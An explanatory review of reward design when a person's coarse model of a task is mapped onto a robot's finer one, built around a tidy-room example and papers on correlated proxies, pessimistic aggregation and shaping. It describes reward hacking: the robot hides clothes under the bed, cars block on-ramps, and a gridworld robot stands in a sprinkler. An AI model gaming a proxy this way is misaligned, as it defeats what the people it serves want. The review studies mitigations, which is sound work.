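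Demski proposes a harder version, in which someone's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. That is why they are honest, work hard and don't murder their relatives. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they wouldn't know what to do, and they wouldn't trust their own first reaction. A robot might predict that reaction perfectly, but this wouldn't show what the person would want after thinking it through.

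Some concepts in the coarse model have only a loose counterpart in the fine one. Demski notes that many psychologists think of depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, with no single underlying condition. Suppose some people want to get rid of depression but can't understand this more detailed account, and a robot models each symptom but has no variable for depression. If the robot used the people's simpler model, it would waste its information about the symptoms. If it aimed only to change their beliefs, it might convince them that they were cured when they weren't.

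### Who should choose the map

Demski objects to looking for a general rule that matches one model to another and imposing it from outside, because how to translate a person's values is partly a matter of that person's preferences. An ideal Bayesian agent would want an AI to maximise the agent's expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs, and would have no reason to accept a rule that kept its utility function but replaced its beliefs with the AI's. If the AI thinks the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the person won't trust the AI's plans even if the AI's utility function is perfect.

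Demski therefore wants the AI to learn the person's prior as well as their values. He argues that this loses nothing if the person would trust the AI's model, because an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust that model too. Suppose that in Case B the person considers two hypotheses: hidden mess lasts from one step to the next with probability 0.9, or with probability 0.5. They give the first a probability of 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent. The robot watches for ten steps, and hidden mess comes back out on five of them. Updating the person's prior raises the probability of the second hypothesis, which is correct, from 10 to 95 per cent, and the robot puts the clothes away. If the person had given that hypothesis a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have changed the plan.

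Demski means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour or their brains, because real people's beliefs are often confused. This could also help with ghosts, since people have often discovered that something they valued doesn't exist. The AI should learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries people approve of, not just how they tend to react.

Wentworth replies that Demski's objection combines two claims. He agrees that the best solution would need an account of how people should handle concepts that have no counterpart, because there is no obviously correct way to do so. But he doubts that a general method for finding correspondences is out of reach. Such a method should report an error for ghosts instead of returning the nearest match. If the world contains natural abstractions of the kind he expects, errors would be fairly rare.

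Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that concepts converge. Small children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what the words could refer to, and neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. This supports the hope that most ordinary concepts have counterparts, but it is weaker evidence that the distinctions a person would care about in situations they have never considered have them too.

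Case A is harder for Wentworth's reply than ghosts are, because it doesn't produce an error. A unique correspondence exists and preserves every transition in the person's model, but it may not match what the person means by "tidy". Demski's approach would let the person decide whether it does, but they may not have a settled answer.

Demski later suggested a test that doesn't require the person to understand the robot's states. The person should believe that the robot's estimates of the things they care about track the truth. People already defer in this way, for instance when they trust an experienced psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own. A person who wants the clothes in their place could similarly trust the robot to judge whether the room is tidy, if they had reason to believe that it checks more than the floor.

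## Using a coarse reward when the conditions fail

Few state maps meet all the conditions above, but a designer may still have to give the robot a reward. The designer can divide the doubtful blocks and ask the person about the pieces, keep the robot close to behaviour the person already knows, have it assume the worst about each block, or use the coarse model only to speed up learning. These options differ in what the person must do, and some do not help in Case A, where hidden mess lasts as long as real order but is truly worth −3 a step.

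### Splitting blocks and asking about the pieces

Partition refinement splits a block when its states behave differently, and the person then only has to assign rewards to the new blocks. This works well in Case B, where hidden mess soon comes back. The person assigns a reward of 1 to both halves of Tidy, and the robot puts the clothes away.

Designers already redraw coarse models by hand when they visibly fail. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, laid a grid over a continuous world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. A door takes up only part of its grid cell, so mapping each position to the cell that contains it would have hidden which side of a locked door the agent was on, and the planner would have set impossible subgoals. They instead assigned the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring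 cell on that side.

But a difference in behaviour is a poor guide to what the person cares about. In the earlier example with five fine states, refinement would have led the robot to ask about locked and unlocked furniture, which the person values equally, but never to ask them to compare the wardrobe with the chest. In Case A, refinement finds nothing to split, so it doesn't prompt the robot to ask about the space under the bed.

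A change in the within-block weights could prompt the robot to ask the person a question. A reward averaged over the familiar cleaner's rooms goes wrong only when these weights change, and the robot can calculate that change without knowing the true reward. Here its plan would raise the share of tidy rooms with a mess under the bed from 5 to 100 per cent. Before carrying out the plan, the robot could ask whether a room with clothes under the bed is at least 85 per cent as good as one where everything is in its place, because the best plan in Case A changes at that threshold. The answer is worth almost 32 units to the person.

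This requires a record of familiar behaviour and a person who can answer questions, possibly many of them. If the room has twenty equally convenient hiding places, a robot that is told "no" about the bed can move on to the space behind the sofa, and may have to ask twenty times before it tries the wardrobe.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

A robot that can't ask can still avoid changing the mix too much. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, because it seems to capture what they want under behaviour they can imagine. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that some base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition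 excludes small reversals in the ranking of two good policies, which make almost every pair of rewards hackable under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues.

If the familiar cleaner is the base policy in Case A and starts from an untidy room, it spends 67.3 per cent of its discounted time in Put away, 3.5 per cent in Hidden and 29.2 per cent in Untidy. The lifted and true rewards then have a correlation of 0.44, so the lifted reward qualifies as a proxy. The policy that maximises the lifted reward always hides things. Its true return is −24.8, compared with 5.67 for the cleaner, so this is reward hacking by this definition.

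To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the difference between the states and actions the new policy visits and those the base policy visits. The tidy room's rewards depend only on states, so states are enough here. Write μ₀(s) for the share of discounted time that the base policy π₀ spends in state s, and μ(s) for the new policy's share. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ μ(s)² / μ₀(s) − 1, summing over all states s.

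It is zero if the shares are equal, and large if the new policy spends much of its time in states that were rare before. Let J be the return multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it an average reward per step. R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and each σ the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Their theorem states that

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × {[J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)}.

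If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is truly better than the old one. The robot should therefore maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

In the tidy room, λ is 0.41. Always hiding things raises the lifted reward by 0.12 a step but has a penalty of 1.74. Always putting them away lowers the lifted reward slightly and has a penalty of 0.08. With the penalty included, the robot does best by copying the cleaner exactly, which gives a true return of 5.67. This avoids the disaster but is 1.36 less than the robot would get by putting things away, an improvement it could not discover from the lifted reward.

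The robot copies the cleaner's bad habits along with the good ones. With the gripper that never fails, it clears the floor at the first attempt, and the gain outweighs the penalty. But it still hides the clothes in 5 per cent of cases, because changing that share would increase the penalty without adding any lifted reward. Its true return is 6.61, compared with 8.26 for always putting things away.

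#### Why visited states matter more than actions

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. They usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies' action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost none of the penalties based only on actions can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

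They also prefer χ² to KL because χ² grows faster when a robot spends time in states the cleaner rarely visits. A robot that always hides things spends 23 times as much of its time in Hidden as the cleaner does. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 3.1, whereas χ² uses the ratio itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. In a small gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. The table shows median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty strength for each method.

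| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | True reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

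In RLHF, each response is a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same and the RLHF row compares only KL with χ². The visit penalty prevented reward hacking everywhere and usually improved on the base policy by a useful amount, but in the pandemic task it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Selecting the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

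#### States that the base policy never visits

The theorem covers only policies that stay within the states the base policy sometimes visits and the actions it sometimes takes there. Suppose the familiar cleaner had never hidden anything. The lifted and true rewards would agree in every state the cleaner visits, so r would be 1 and λ would be zero. The guarantee would depend entirely on the robot never hiding anything, and a designer who calculated λ but forgot this condition would have no protection.

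The condition is also hard to enforce. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still went to places the base policy never visits, because the discriminator received too few updates. More updates greatly reduced these visits. They found none in two environments, but warn that the discriminator may have failed to detect them.

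### Assuming the worst about each block

*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) starts with fixed within-block weights and lets an opponent shift them, for each block and action, in whatever way hurts the robot most. A parameter ω limits the total change. At ω = 0 the weights stay fixed, and at ω = 2 the opponent can put all the weight on a single fine state.

With ω = 2, the forecast for a policy is never higher than its real return. Compared with the best policy that treats each block uniformly, the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), where e is half the largest spread of optimal values within a block. This removes the same factor of 1/(1 − γ) as Van Roy's visit-based weights, and it doesn't require finding weights that fit the resulting policy. The pessimistic method takes hardly any extra time; in a test with 1,600 blocks, one update took 8.8 milliseconds instead of 8.7.

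Petrik and Subramanian tested a pessimistic version of aggregation on a pendulum-balancing task. They added a reward for a steep tilt that only a bad policy would reach. As they increased this reward, ordinary aggregation became unreliable, while the pessimistic version stayed much more stable.

In Case B, pessimism lowers the bound on the loss from 184 to 10.2 but doesn't improve the plan. The opponent makes every tidy room as short-lived as Hidden, so the model predicts 6.21 for hiding things and 4.50 for putting them away, and the robot still hides them. The forecast for hiding is now correct, but the forecast for putting things away is too low.

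#### A robot that never tidies

Petrik and Subramanian assume the fine rewards are known. If the person knows only that a tidy room might be worth anything from −3 to 1 a step, a fully pessimistic robot counts every tidy step as −3. It then expects −24.8 from hiding things, −21.1 from putting them away, and 0 from leaving them on the floor, so it never tidies.

Limited pessimism doesn't lead to the right plan either. The cleaner's weights make an average tidy room worth 0.8. If the opponent can raise the share of hidden mess from there by up to ω/2, the worst average is 0.8 − 2ω. When ω is below 0.4, a tidy room still looks worth having, so the robot gets one as fast as possible by hiding things. When ω is above 0.4, the robot leaves the clothes on the floor. No value of ω makes it put them away, because both ways of tidying lead to the same block.

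The robot has to be pessimistic about fine states instead, and it needs at least one good state to aim for. Suppose it assumes that every tidy state is worth −3 until told otherwise, and the person confirms that a room with everything in the wardrobe is worth 1. The robot then puts the clothes away, for a return of 7.03. It needs only this one answer even if there are twenty hiding places, whereas an optimistic robot may have to ask about all of them. This caution lowers the return by 1.23 if the person wouldn't have minded a mess under the bed.

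#### Pessimism based on familiar behaviour

Liu and colleagues use familiar behaviour to decide how pessimistic to be. Their robot maximises its return under the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. For a base policy π₀, and with the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀, this means maximising

r × J(π, R̃) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J(π, R̃)²).

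This closely resembles the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, but here the worst case is exact. In the tidy room, only two rewards have the right mean, standard deviation and correlation under the cleaner. One is the true reward, which gives 1 to Put away and −3 to Hidden, and the other gives 0.6 to Put away and 4.6 to Hidden. The robot does worse under the first if it hides things more often than the cleaner does, and worse under the second if it hides them less often, so it again copies the cleaner.

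Liu and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features the robot is most exposed to. In versions of the same five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their true rewards were competitive. But the worst-case figures exclude any run that reached a state or action the base policy never visits, which is where the reward is unconstrained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In the tidy room, calculating that r is 0.44 requires knowing that hidden mess is worth −3.

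#### Discounting uncertain rewards

A milder form of pessimism reduces a reward in proportion to how uncertain it is. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(α × disagreement among value estimates + β × disagreement among human ratings),

where λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where there is more disagreement.

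The main test is a grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that give the agent a misleading reward of 4. Three simulated annotators rate the states. One is stable and cautious, another consistently gives the traps a moderate reward, and the third rates them erratically. On the largest grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,289.5 for a standard learner. Its mean reward was 1.23, compared with the standard learner's 165.87. Singha explains that the agent gives up the trap rewards by design, but with a mean reward this low, it is unclear how reliably it reached the goal.

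These results provide little evidence about whether disagreement reveals errors in real rewards, since Singha programmed the annotators to disagree at the traps. In Case A, three people who all think in terms of Tidy and Untidy would give Hidden the same rating. Estimates learned from those ratings would agree too, so the robot would apply no discount and hide the clothes. If one of the three looked under the bed and reported −3, the discount at λ = 1 and α = β = 0.5 would cut the lifted reward for Hidden from 1 to 0.46, enough to make putting things away the better plan. The formula also makes a bad action look less bad under uncertainty, because dividing a negative value brings it closer to zero.

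### Using coarse values only as guidance

A coarse model can also help a robot learn without changing which policies are optimal. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) solve the coarse model first and use its optimal values as a shaping potential, Φ(s) = V̄*(φ(s)). This encourages the robot to move towards blocks with high values in the coarse model.

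In Case B, shaping gives hiding things an immediate advantage of 0.41 over trying to put them away, so a robot that has just started learning will tend to hide them. As it learns that hidden mess comes back, it switches to putting things away. Shaping lowers the return of both plans by 8.26, the coarse value of an untidy room, so putting things away still has the higher return, by 0.82. Because the robot calculates the shaping term from the state it actually reaches, it avoids the remainder that distorted inferred rewards.

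Shaping distorts the returns when training episodes have limited length, because after n steps the shaping terms add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the episode ends. Setting Φ to zero at the end would remove this distortion, but then every episode that missed the goal would have the same return, and the robot would get no lasting guidance. Cipollone and colleagues keep the distortion and run two learners. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience with the original reward and produces the policy the robot finally uses.

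In simulated tests, a robot had to find a goal in a building. With eight rooms, ordinary Q-learning didn't converge within 250,000 steps, but a robot guided by the coarse model did, even counting the steps spent on that model. When the coarse model included passages that didn't exist in the building, including one straight to the goal, the robot learned more slowly but still found the right route.

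Jewett and Saisubramanian add subgoals to the shaping. At each step, their planner looks up the agent's block, finds the best next block in the coarse model, and gives the agent that block as a target. The fine state and the task together determine the subgoal, so adding it does not change the best achievable policy. After training on mazes with at most one wall across the path, the agent solved over 90 per cent of new mazes with two or three. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it succeeded with green and yellow ones 60 per cent of the time. Both experiments used a detailed grid as the coarse model. A coarse model that distinguished only rooms helped little in single-room mazes.

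#### Guidance needs a reward of its own

The optimum stays the same only because the coarse values are added to a reward the robot already has on the fine states. If that reward is the lifted one, the optimum in Case A is still to hide things, and the robot may learn to do so even faster with guidance. If the robot gets −3 for each step in Hidden, which someone has to specify, it eventually puts things away.

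The experiments don't test this problem. Cipollone and colleagues assume that the fine goal states are exactly those that map to a coarse goal, so all goal states in a block are equally good. Jewett and Saisubramanian also reward the agent only for completing the task. They suggest that people can use the coarse model to express preferences that this reward leaves out. But their theorem implies that such preferences affect how the agent learns, not which policy is optimal, so a fully trained agent need not follow them.

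### Matching the response to the failure

The table shows the true return from an untidy room. The pessimistic robot is unsure how much tidy rooms are worth in Case A and how long they stay tidy in Case B.

| Response | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the coarse plan | −24.8 | 6.21 |
| Split blocks by the stability test alone | −24.8 | 7.03 |
| Split Tidy and ask about both parts | 7.03 | 7.03 |
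| Stay near the familiar cleaner | 5.67 | 7.03 |
| Assume the worst within each block | 0 | 6.21 |
| Coarse values as guidance, lifted reward | −24.8 | 7.03 |
| Coarse values as guidance, true fine reward | 7.03 | 7.03 |

When the reward is right and only the forecasts are wrong, the designer can split the unstable blocks or let the robot learn in the fine model, guided by the coarse values. Staying near the cleaner does no harm in Case B, because the lifted and true rewards are identical, so the recommended penalty is zero. A designer who didn't know this might set a penalty anyway and lose some of the benefit.

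When states in one block differ in worth, the best response is to ask the person about them, if the person can answer. If nobody can, staying near familiar behaviour is the safest choice for a task that someone has already done acceptably many times. This helps little with a new task that has no base policy to copy. Pessimism is then the remaining option, and it makes sense if a mistake would do serious harm and the robot can safely do nothing. In the tidy room, the robot can leave the clothes on the floor, which is worth 0, but a robot already carrying a vase may have no safe way to do nothing.

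Guidance is also useful when a person wants to advise the robot on how to do the task. In Case B, a large enough bonus for hiding makes the robot keep hiding things indefinitely. If the person leaves the reward unchanged and puts the same advice into the potential, the robot tries hiding first and stops once the clothes come back out.
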